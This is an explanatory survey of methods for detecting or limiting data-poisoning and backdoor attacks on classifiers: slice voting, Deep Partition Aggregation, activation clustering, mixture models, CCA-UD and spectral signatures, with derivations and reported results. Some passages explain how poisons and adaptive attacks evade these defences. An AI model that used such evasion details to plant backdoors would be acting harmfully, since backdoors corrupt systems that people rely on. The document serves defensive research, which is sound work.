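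Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught all the attack messages without flagging any ordinary spam, although Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

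The defence failed against a focused attack, which aims to block one message that the victim has not yet received. A dishonest contractor might send spam containing the names of a rival's company and products, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. The validation set consists of past mail, most of which doesn't contain those words, so training on the spam barely changes the filter's errors on that set. In the experiments, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target message changed how the filter classified 60% of those messages.

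A backdoor should escape this test for the same reason. If none of the validation photographs has a yellow square, a training photograph that teaches the model about yellow squares causes almost no errors on them. If the validation set includes some of the 100 poisoned photographs, training on another one might even reduce the measured errors, because they are all labelled "speed limit". The method needs a validation set that has no poisoned photographs but does have correctly labelled ones with yellow squares, which a developer who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to include.

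The number of training runs is another obstacle. Testing 10,000 examples with five draws each takes at least 50,000 runs, which is feasible for a spam filter trained on 20 messages but much less so for a large neural network.

### Voting among models trained on separate slices

The random split in the earlier example spreads the poisoned photographs over many parts. If they all arrived on the same afternoon, dividing the dataset by date would keep them in one part. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) used this idea to clean the training data of anomaly sensors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. A sensor trained on traffic that includes an attack may learn to treat that attack as normal.

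Their method assumes that any particular attack is brief. A worm, for example, floods a network for a while and then fades as administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. The researchers cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model, which they call a micro-model, on each. Every micro-model then labelled each packet in a further 100 hours of traffic as normal (0) or abnormal (1). The score of packet $P_j$ is the weighted share of micro-models that called it abnormal:

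$$\text{SCORE}(P_j) = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_{j,i}$$

Here $L_{j,i}$ is the label from micro-model $i$, $w_i$ is that model's weight, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. The weights are either equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. The method removes every packet whose score exceeds a threshold $V$ and trains the final sensor on the rest.

The threshold determines how widespread an attack can be before the vote fails. Suppose the attack appears in a share $N_p$ of the slices, and the models have equal weights. The models trained on those slices call its packets normal, and the others, if they work, call them abnormal. The score is then $1 - N_p$, and the method removes the packets only if

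$$1 - N_p > V$$

At a threshold of 0.35, the vote can remove an attack that appears in just under 65% of the slices. A lower threshold would catch attacks that appear in more of the slices, but it would also remove more of the legitimate traffic that is unusual.

Cretu and colleagues tested the method on traffic from three servers. Without cleaning, a sensor called Anagram detected none of the attack packets on any of them. After cleaning, it detected all of them, but its false alarm rate rose from between 0.01% and 0.07% of packets to between 0.10% and 0.34%. The 0.34% rate meant about 2,200 false alarms on a server with 70 attack packets. A second sensor, Payl, improved less. On one server, for example, its detection rate rose from 40% to 61%. These figures are a best case, because the researchers had picked the voting threshold that gave the best detection.

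They then put one attack packet into every slice and into the traffic they used to build the cleaned model. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. Its false alarm rate stayed the same or fell slightly, so an operator watching only the false alarms would not have noticed the drop in detection.

As a remedy, they propose that organisations share their models of abnormal traffic. If an attack has saturated one site's data, the models there classify it as normal, but the same attack may have appeared only briefly at another site and been classified as abnormal. The first site can then remove from its own model whatever the other sites' models classify as abnormal. An adversary would have to run the same attack at all the sites for the same period to defeat this. The remedy works because it gives the developer something outside the poisoned dataset to compare it with.

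### Deep Partition Aggregation

Slice voting gives no guarantee, because a patient adversary can defeat it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduces a vote whose result provably cannot change if the adversary alters fewer than a certain number of examples, however cleverly.

The method divides the training set into $k$ parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a number from each example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder as the number of the part. An example's part depends only on that example, so adding a new image can't move any others to a different part. The developer trains one model on each part, using a fixed order and random seed so that the same data always produces the same model. For a new input, each of the $k$ models predicts a class, and the method returns the most common prediction.

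Inserting or deleting one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes, the runner-up has $n_2$, and the adversary makes $r$ changes, the winner keeps at least $n_1 - r$ votes and the runner-up gets at most $n_2 + r$. The winner stays ahead as long as

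$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r, \quad \text{or} \quad r < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, and "stop" beats "speed limit" by 150 votes to 100. After 24 changes, the worst possible result is 126 to 124, so "stop" still wins. After 25, the result could be a tie at 125, which the method breaks in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed list. "Stop" therefore withstands 25 changes if it comes before "speed limit" on the list and 24 if it doesn't. Altering an existing photograph counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one, so the prediction is safe against 12 altered photographs in either case.

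The argument also works in reverse, so a developer who has only the possibly poisoned data can use it. If the vote on that data is 150 to 100 and the adversary made no more than 24 changes, the original clean data would have given the same answer. The guarantee also covers backdoors, since the input can contain a trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

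This lowers accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. The last column of the table shows how many insertions or deletions there could be with Levine and Feizi still able to guarantee a correct answer for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
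| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

For handwritten digits, 20 examples per part are enough for the vote to be right 93% of the time, even though each model is right only half the time. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into only 50 parts reduces accuracy to 70%, compared with about 93% for the ordinary models that Jin and colleagues trained on all the data. Using more parts there lowers both the accuracy and the guarantee, because the models disagree so much that the winning margins shrink. None of the guarantees in the table reaches 1% of the training data, the share of poisoned photographs in the opening example. But the guarantees describe the worst case, and a real attack may need many more examples to succeed.

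These results fit the conjecture's emphasis on how many examples a model needs. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with stronger data augmentation, in which the training program makes altered copies of each image. The models then needed about half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. The number of changes the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

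Levine and Feizi obtained an even larger gain for attacks that change only labels. Against these attacks, every model can safely learn what the images look like from the whole unlabelled dataset, and needs its own part only for the labels. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate, and for half of the test images it could withstand 392 changed labels. This version assumes that the images are untouched, so it would not protect against an adversary who added the yellow squares to the photographs.

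*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. Jin and colleagues cite it as the state of the art and report that it protects 16% of CIFAR-10 images against 50 poisoned ones.

Deep Partition Aggregation limits the damage from poisoned examples but doesn't identify them, so all 100 stay in the dataset. Recall and precision don't apply because the method removes nothing. The developer also has to run every model on each new input, and doesn't get a clean dataset for training one better model.

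### Grouping examples by what they help to predict

Ordinary cross-validation fails to find poisoned examples because training on some of them helps a model predict the labels of the others. Training on them should be much less helpful for predicting the labels of clean examples, and Jin and colleagues use this difference to find the poisoned ones.

They begin with a measure called self-expansion error. Take a set of examples $S$, train a model on a random fraction of it, usually a quarter or a half, and measure the model's error on all of $S$. The average over many random samples is $\epsilon(S)$. It is low if a small sample of the set is enough to predict the rest. Now add a second set $T$, train on a random sample of both, and again measure the error on $S$ alone. This gives $\epsilon(S|T)$. The set $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if adding it does not reduce the error:

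$$\epsilon(S|T) \geq \epsilon(S)$$

For example, photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit" are unlikely to help a model classify ordinary stop signs.

Suppose a group $S$ mixes clean examples $A$ with poisoned examples $B$, and the two are incompatible in both directions, as are all their subsets. The total error on the group is the error on $A$ plus the error on $B$, so

$$|S|\,\epsilon(S) = |A|\,\epsilon(A|B) + |B|\,\epsilon(B|A) \geq |A|\,\epsilon(A) + |B|\,\epsilon(B)$$

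At least one of $\epsilon(A)$ and $\epsilon(B)$ is then at most $\epsilon(S)$, so every mixed group contains a smaller, unmixed group with an error at least as low. If the developer could find the smallest group with the lowest possible error, that group would be entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so Jin and colleagues use an approximation. They train a model on a random quarter of the current group, compute the loss of every example in the dataset, and keep those with the lowest losses. They repeat this while shrinking the group. On CIFAR-10, the process ends with a group of about 12% of the images. They set that group aside and start again with the remaining images until they have eight groups. They run the whole procedure three times to get 24 groups.

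To decide which images are clean, the procedure trains a model on each group and has all 24 models vote on every image. An image stays if the most common prediction matches its label, or if its loss is in the lower half for its class. A final round of training on CIFAR-10 recovers some of the good images that the vote rejected. The vote resembles cross-validation, except that the procedure first tries to sort the poisoned examples into their own groups.

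Jin and colleagues tested this on 165 combinations of dataset, attack and amount of poison. They counted a defence as successful if adding the trigger caused fewer than 1% of test images to go from correctly to incorrectly classified. The defence succeeded in 134 cases. It succeeded in 50 of 55 cases when the adversary poisoned 5% of a class, and in 36 of 55 at 20%. Against the small patterns on CIFAR-10, with one class relabelled as another, it succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, while the best of three earlier defences succeeded in five. It did worse against larger, semi-transparent images such as a peace sign, succeeding in 12 of 24 cases on CIFAR-10.

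One of the failures came when they labelled pictures of birds as dogs:

| Poisoned images | Poisoned images kept | Good images removed | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 44 | 3,778 | 81.7% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 47 | 3,928 | 83.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 981 | 3,552 | 81.2% | 74.4% |

With 500 poisoned images, recall was about 91%, but precision was only about 10%, because the method also removed almost 4,000 good images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this loss lowered accuracy by only about two points. With 1,000 poisoned images, recall fell to about 2%, yet the method removed nearly as many good images as before. A developer who looked only at the number of removals would not have seen that the defence had failed.

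The method depends on assumptions that the developer can't fully check. More than half of the data must be clean. Models trained on one clean group must predict labels better than chance in other clean groups, but no better than chance in poisoned groups. The theory covers only tasks with two classes, although the experiments used tasks with 10 and 43. In those experiments, adding poisoned images generally lowered accuracy on the clean ones, as the theory requires. The defence also worked in 20 of 24 cases against an adaptive attack that used the grouping algorithm itself to choose which images to poison.

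Jin and colleagues don't explain the failure with 1,000 birds. The approximation may have produced mixed groups, so that many of the voting models had learned the trigger and predicted the false labels, just as the five-fold models do in the opening example.

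## How does clustering find poisoned examples?

Clustering depends on the model learning the backdoor's trigger, the same learning that makes cross-validation fail. A model that links yellow squares to "speed limit" must detect yellow squares somewhere in its layers, so the poisoned photographs should have unusual representations.

### Same label, different features

Suppose the last hidden layer of a traffic-sign classifier has three neurons. One responds to large digits, one to red octagons and one to yellow squares. The final layer computes a score for "speed limit" by multiplying the three outputs by 3, −2 and 5, then adding the results.

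| Photograph | Digits | Octagon | Square | Score for "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary stop sign | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Stop sign with a yellow square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Speed-limit sign with a yellow square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The ordinary speed-limit sign and the stop sign with the square get the same score, so a developer can't tell them apart from the network's predictions. But their representations, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), differ in every position. The same reasoning applies to real networks, though they have many more neurons and few of them correspond to anything with a name.

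Clustering and the related spectral methods assume that poisoned and clean examples occupy different regions of the representation space, which is called latent separability. An adversary can try to violate this assumption.

The natural variety within a class could also form groups. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, suggest why the poisoned group should stand out more. The network has to tell real stop signs from real speed-limit signs, so it learns features that separate them, and a poisoned stop sign still has many of the features of a stop sign. Training never forces the network to separate two kinds of genuine speed-limit sign, because they share a label. To illustrate this, Chen and colleagues merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned images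 lay close to the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another.

Clean-label poisons should be harder to separate. In the last row of the table, a speed-limit sign with a yellow square differs from an ordinary one in only one position.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, was to their knowledge the first to find backdoor poisons without a trusted set. It has six steps:

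1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Record each training example's representation in the last hidden layer, called its activations.
3. Separate the activations by label, so that the next steps compare speed-limit signs only with other speed-limit signs.
4. Compress each list of activations to about ten numbers. In very long lists, the distances between near and far points become hard to tell apart.
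5. Split each class into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

They compressed the lists with independent component analysis, a method for finding directions in the data that vary independently. Reducing each list to six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as reducing it to ten.

K-means with two clusters looks for the split that minimises

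$$\sum_{j=1}^{2} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert a_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the compressed activation of example $i$, $C_j$ is a cluster and $\mu_j$ is its mean. The usual algorithm starts with two trial centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

The first tests used MNIST. The trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in a corner, and each poisoned image was labeled as the next digit up. With 10% of the data poisoned, the two clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 58.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 15.8% at the 10% rate, so the method relies heavily on what the network has learned.

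Chen and colleagues also put an image like a Post-it note on stop signs from the LISA traffic-sign dataset and labelled them as speed-limit signs. Clustering separated the poisoned images perfectly from the clean ones at poison rates of 15% and 33%. At 10% or less, the researchers could not plant the backdoor. Clustering also worked perfectly on film reviews at 10%, and on a class of warning signs that mixed pedestrian crossings, road dips and many other signs.

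These scores measure only how well the two clusters match the poisoned and clean examples. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned must still decide which cluster to remove, if either.

### Is either cluster poisoned?

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. A developer who deleted the smaller cluster from every class would throw away a large part of a clean dataset, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which clusters, if any, are poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three rules on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

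| Measure | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Retraining ratio | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |

The simplest rule compares the sizes of the clusters. K-means tends to cut a clean class into roughly equal halves, whereas a class with 15% poison splits 85 to 15. If the developer believes an adversary can't have poisoned more than a certain share of a class, any cluster smaller than that share is suspect. But clean and poisoned classes can split in nearly the same proportions. The smaller cluster held 29% of the poisoned warning-sign class and 30% of each of two clean MNIST classes. A threshold of 33%, the highest poison rate in the experiments, would have flagged both clean classes.

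The silhouette score measures how distinct the two clusters are. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A point with $a = 2$ and $b = 8$ scores 0.75, while a point equally far from both clusters scores 0. A high average suggests that the class really contains two groups, and the developer treats the smaller one as poisoned. Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 when there is no clean data for comparison. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes without a false alarm. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 with or without poison, so no threshold could have separated the two versions.

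*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found more overlap between the scores of clean image sets and those of sets containing backdoor examples, and many clean sets had high scores. The study examined weaknesses that arise in ordinary training, so the network had never trained on the triggers and was less likely to represent them separately. Still, the high scores of the clean sets suggest that this method could raise false alarms.

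The third rule removes a cluster, trains a new model on everything else, and uses it to classify the removed examples. If $l$ examples get their recorded label and $p$ get the most common other label, the cluster is suspect when

$$\frac{l}{p} < 1$$

This amounts to cross-validation with the cluster as the held-out fold. Holding out a cluster, unlike holding out a random fold, can remove nearly all the poisoned examples from the training data at once, so the new model classifies the poisoned stop signs as stop signs.

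Chen and colleagues found this rule the most reliable of the three, and the table shows a wide gap between poisoned and clean classes. But it needs up to two training runs for each class, so up to 86 for a dataset with 43 kinds of traffic sign. It also depends on the clustering, because if many poisoned examples were in the other cluster, the new model could learn the trigger from them.

A person can check the result by looking at a cluster as a whole. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging its images or arranging them in a mosaic. In the film-review test, one cluster held 4,798 reviews and the other 479. The trigger was an odd signature at the end of each poisoned review, and a program that extracts common topics listed it among the main words of the smaller cluster.

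### Why k-means misses rare poisons

Chen and colleagues reported no detection results for poison rates much below 10% of a class. Smaller groups are harder to separate with k-means, even when they are far from the clean data.

Take a class of 6,000 examples. The clean ones form a round, bell-shaped cloud with variance 1 along each axis, and the poisoned ones lie 10 units from its centre. Anyone looking at a plot would see two groups. Splitting groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ points whose centres are a distance $d$ apart lowers the k-means objective by

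$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2} d^2$$

With 600 poisoned examples, the reduction is 5,400 × 600 / 6,000 × 100 = 54,000. With 10, it is only about 1,000.

K-means could instead cut the clean cloud in half. The mean of each half is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8 units, from the old centre, which lowers the objective by $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, for each clean example. With 5,990 clean examples, the total reduction is roughly 3,800. The algorithm therefore isolates the 600 poisoned examples but not the 10. With only 10, it produces two nearly equal halves, which is a sign of a clean class under the size rule.

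Running k-means several times doesn't help. One run may, by chance, start from centres that let it isolate the ten poisoned examples, but programs usually keep the run with the lowest objective, and that run splits the clean data in half.

Comparing the two reductions shows that the poisoned share of the class must be at least about $0.64/d^2$. That is about 40 examples out of 6,000 at a distance of 10 units, and about 4% of the class at 4 units. Natural subgroups can raise the requirement, because separating two kinds of clean sign lowers the objective more than cutting through one round cloud.

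Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024) measured the effect on MNIST in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. They compared activation clustering, using the size rule, with their own method, CCA-UD. In the attack shown here, the trigger was a 3×3-pixel pattern and the poisoned images had wrong labels. The figures are averages over attacks on each of the ten digits.

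| Poisoned share of the class | Recall, activation clustering | Recall, CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 90.8% |
| 5.0% | 9.9% | 98.9% |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.9% |
| 13.4% | 79.2% | 99.9% |
| 18.6% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 25.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 35.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 55.0% | 0% | 100% |

The figures of 9.9%, 39.5% and 79.2% are close to what we would see if activation clustering found nearly all the poisoned images for one, four and eight of the ten digits, respectively, and none for the rest. Chen and colleagues' almost perfect result at 10% doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they used a different network and trigger and scored the clusters before applying any decision rule.

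The zeros at the bottom of the table have another cause. At 35.9% poisoning, a suitable threshold could still have separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, but Guo and colleagues had set the threshold using clean data, and the poisoned cluster was too large to fall below it. At 55%, most of the images were poisoned, so the size rule would have flagged the clean ones.

### Mixture models

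One repair is to let the data determine the number of clusters. A Gaussian mixture model describes a class as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, called components, each with its own centre, shape and share of the examples. More components generally fit the data better, so the developer needs a penalty for adding them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) supplies one. In the form given by Li, Miller and colleagues, in *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, it is

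$$\text{BIC} = \frac{1}{2} m \log n - L$$

where $m$ is the number of parameters in the model, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L$ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model fits better. The developer picks the number of components with the lowest BIC.

This can solve the problem of the ten poisoned examples. Suppose the developer has compressed the activations to two numbers. Splitting the clean cloud in two now barely improves the fit, because one bell-shaped component already fits it well. A component for the poisoned examples adds six parameters: two for its centre, three for its shape and one for its share. These increase the BIC's penalty by $\frac{1}{2} \times 6 \times \log 6{,}000$, or about 26. If the poisoned examples also have variance 1 along each axis, the new component raises $L$ by almost 390, so adding it improves the BIC.

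The penalty grows quickly with the length of the representation. For a layer of 64 neurons, a component with an unrestricted shape needs 2,145 parameters, which add about 9,300 to the penalty, so ten poisoned examples at the same distance would be too few to justify a component. Li and colleagues reduce the penalty by restricting the shapes components can take.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis built a backdoor defence called Cluster Impurity on such mixtures in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers* (2019). *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) reports that on MNIST, the BIC gave one cluster for a clean class and two for a poisoned one, so a decision rule was almost unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, there were 18 clusters across the ten classes, only one of which stood out as poisoned. Clean classes can evidently have several clusters too, so the developer still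 has to decide which clusters to remove.

Xiang and colleagues identify poisoned clusters by slightly blurring every image and counting how many of the model's predictions change. Blurring should not change the prediction for most clean images. But if it erases the trigger from a poisoned image of an aeroplane, the model will classify the image as an aeroplane instead of a bird. The method removes a cluster if enough of its predictions change.

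They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 poisoned images in a class with 5,000 clean ones, using a trigger that altered a single pixel. Its recall was between 96% and 99%, depending on how strongly they altered the pixel, and it removed less than 0.5% of the clean images. Activation clustering's recall was between 62% and 85%, even though they specified which class was under attack and which cluster to remove. Because the poisoned images made up a sixth of their class, these results don't show how well either method finds rare poisons.

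The blurring test relies on the trigger being a fine detail. Guo and colleagues tried a trigger that gradually brightens the image from one side to the other, which blurring barely affects. Against this trigger, Cluster Impurity's recall was 0% at every poison rate they tested. Clean-label poisons also defeat the test because they are correctly labeled, so a poisoned image labeled "bird" still looks like a bird after blurring.

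Li and colleagues model each class with a mixture, without any blurring, and check whether another class's mixture fits an example better. They move such examples to the other mixture, then shrink or delete the component the examples came from. If the total BIC falls, they treat the examples as poisoned. They designed this mainly for attacks that flip labels to lower overall accuracy, rather than for backdoors.

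The experiment used five classes of CIFAR-10, with 4,000 clean images and 800 mislabelled ones in each. The method found 93% of the mislabelled images but also removed 16% of the clean ones. Accuracy recovered from 74.3% to 84.2%, close to the 86.3% of a model trained on clean data. The method worked less well against a clean-label attack, probably because no other class fit the poisoned images better. The attack success rate fell from 93% to about 46%, which would still leave a usable backdoor.

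Even without an attack, the method removed 789 genuine messages from a set of about 17,500 emails. A classifier trained without these messages labelled only 59% of them correctly, so they were probably hard examples, like the ones cross-validation tends to flag. Each of CIFAR-10's clean classes needed between 11 and 15 components, so two clusters describe them poorly. The number of groups a developer finds also depends partly on the cluster shapes the model allows.

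### Density-based clustering and centroid analysis

K-means misses rare poisoned examples because the thousands of clean ones dominate its objective. Density-based clustering avoids this by using only each point's neighbourhood. Guo and colleagues chose DBSCAN, which defines a core point as one with at least a set number of points within a set distance. It joins neighbouring core points into clusters, adds the points on their edges, and treats everything else as outliers, so the number of clusters depends on the data.

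For each class, CCA-UD compresses each example's representation to two numbers, then runs DBSCAN. A cluster must contain a core point, which has at least 20 points within a distance of 0.8, counting itself. Ten poisoned examples would be too few to form their own cluster, but CCA-UD also flags outliers, so it would still catch them if they stayed far from the clean data after compression.

The second part of the method decides which clusters are poisoned, and it needs a trusted set with a few clean examples of every class. It works with the full representations. It averages the members of a cluster to get their centroid, and subtracts the centroid of the trusted examples from the same class:

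$$\beta = \bar{r}_{\text{cluster}} - \bar{r}_{\text{trusted}}$$

It then adds $\beta$ to the representations of trusted examples from the other classes and passes the results to the model's final layers. If the model then assigns enough of these examples to the class under inspection, the cluster is poisoned.

The three-neuron classifier shows why this can work even for clean-label poisons. A cluster of speed-limit signs with yellow squares has the centroid (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the trusted speed-limit signs' centroid, (1, 0, 0), leaves (0, 0, 1), which represents the yellow square alone. Adding this to an ordinary stop sign gives (0, 1, 1) and raises its score for "speed limit" from −2 to 3. A clean cluster's centroid should be close to the trusted one, so adding the difference would change very little.

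The test doesn't use the size of the cluster, so it also works when most of a class is poisoned. For clean-label attacks, Guo and colleagues report recall of at least 95% on MNIST and 100% on pictures of clothing. With three different triggers planted in a set of faces, recall was 99.7% and the false positive rate was 0.6%.

The false positive rate on MNIST was about 5%, because Guo and colleagues had set the threshold to produce that rate on clean data. When 2.5% of a class was poisoned, the method removed roughly 3,000 good images from the whole dataset to catch about 140 poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was 0.2% and recall was 99.6%.

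CCA-UD drops the assumptions that there are only two groups, that the poisoned one is smaller and that blurring removes the trigger. It still needs the trusted set to be clean and the poisoned examples to lie apart from the clean ones. The evidence comes only from image classifiers and attacks with a success rate above 90%. A weaker backdoor might leave a fainter trace in the representations, so these results may overstate how well the method would find one.

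## What do spectral methods and robust statistics add?

K-means can miss a small poisoned group because splitting the clean majority lowers its objective more than separating out the poisoned examples would. Spectral methods look for a direction in which poisoned examples lie unusually far from the centre, then rank every example by its distance along that direction instead of dividing the class into groups. Robust statistics help when natural variation among the clean examples hides that direction.

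### How a small group stretches the data

The representations of one class form a cloud of points, with the mean at its centre. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance from the centre, measured along that direction only, so a cigar-shaped cloud has high variance along its length and low variance across it. The covariance matrix is a table from which one can compute the variance in any direction. The direction with the highest variance is called the top singular direction.

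A poisoned group stretches the cloud towards itself. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, show that if a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, the covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{c} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{p} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

Here $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances of the clean and the poisoned examples, and $\Delta$ is the gap between their means. The term with $\Delta$ adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ of variance, only along the line that joins the two means. If 2% of the examples are poisoned and their mean is 10 units from the clean mean, the term adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 100 = 1.96. Because the distance is squared, half as many poisoned examples add about as much variance if their mean is 1.4 times as far away.

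### Spectral signatures

If the added variance is large enough, the top direction points roughly towards the poisoned group. Tran and colleagues call this trace a spectral signature, and use it as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record each example's representation in a late layer.
2. For each class, subtract the mean from every representation.
3. Find the top singular direction $v$.
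4. Score each example by its squared projection, $\tau_i = \left((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\right)^2$, where $r_i$ is its representation and $\bar{r}$ is the class mean.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from every class, 1.5 times as many as the developer believes an adversary could have planted.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The projection is the example's position along $v$. Squaring it treats both sides of the centre alike, since the developer doesn't know which side the poisoned examples are on.

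Tran and colleagues also prove a lemma about when this ranking works. Suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and that fewer than half of the examples are poisoned. If

$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ are the two means, then some threshold on the distance along $v$ separates the groups almost completely. Less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples lie beyond it, and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones lie within it. The proof has two parts. A gap this large forces the top direction to line up closely with the line between the means. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from their own mean, then keeps the groups from overlapping much.

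The required gap grows as the poison gets rarer. It is about 7.7 times $\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned, 17 times at 2% and 24 times at 1%.

The lemma doesn't guarantee that a network will produce such a gap, so this has to be tested by experiment. It doesn't guarantee high precision either. In a class of 5,000 with 100 poisoned examples, up to 97 good ones could lie beyond the threshold, so almost half of the removals could be mistakes. The basic lemma also describes ideal distributions. The version for a real sample requires the squared gap to be at least $10\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, and it needs more examples as the representation gets longer.

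### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, using a single pixel or a small X or L shape as the trigger. In 12 of the 18 attacks they report with 250 poisoned images, the success rate was above 95%, and the method left at most one poisoned image in the data. In the other six, with success rates between 74% and 90%, it left between 1 and 57. A weaker backdoor therefore seems to leave a fainter signature. The remaining poisoned images did little harm, since after retraining every attack's success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

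The same method failed on raw pixels, even without data augmentation. The poison was much more visible in the representations, where adding marked cars to the class "cat" raised the top singular value, a measure of the spread along the top direction, from 1,017 to 1,884.

To test whether natural subgroups could hide the signature, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and labelled marked cars as pets. The method still removed every poisoned image. When they labelled marked pets as cars instead, it left at most six.

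The method discards more good data than these results suggest. With an estimate of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 images removed are good. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at about 92% to 93%, probably because CIFAR-10 has enough images to spare.

### When natural variation hides the poison

The direction of greatest variance may not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Suppose a class has 5,000 examples, each represented by two numbers. The clean examples have a variance of 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second. An adversary planted 100 of the 5,000 examples (2%), which vary in the same way but are shifted by 5 units on the second axis. The shift adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 25 = 0.49 to the variance on the second axis, bringing it to 1.49. This is still far below the variance of 100 on the first axis,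 where the two groups don't differ.

| | Variance on first axis | Variance on second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 100 | 1 |
| All examples | 100 | 1.49 |
| All examples, rescaled by the clean covariance | 1 | 1.49 |
| All examples, rescaled by their own covariance | 1 | 1 |

Without rescaling, the first axis is the top direction by a wide margin, and the poisoned examples look like all the others on it. Removing the 150 examples with the highest scores would catch about three poisoned ones, no more than removing 150 at random. The poisoned group would have to be about 71 units away, instead of 5, for the second axis to become the top direction.

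Rescaling by the clean covariance, called whitening, divides every position on the first axis by 10 and leaves the second axis unchanged. Clean examples then vary equally in all directions, so the extra variance of 0.49 along the second axis makes it the top direction. If both groups are bell-shaped, removing the 150 highest-scoring examples catches about 99 of the 100 poisoned ones. The lemma would require a gap of 17 units even after whitening, so its condition is far from necessary.

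The covariance of the whole class can't replace the clean covariance, because dividing by it would shrink the second axis until its variance was also 1, and no direction would stand out.

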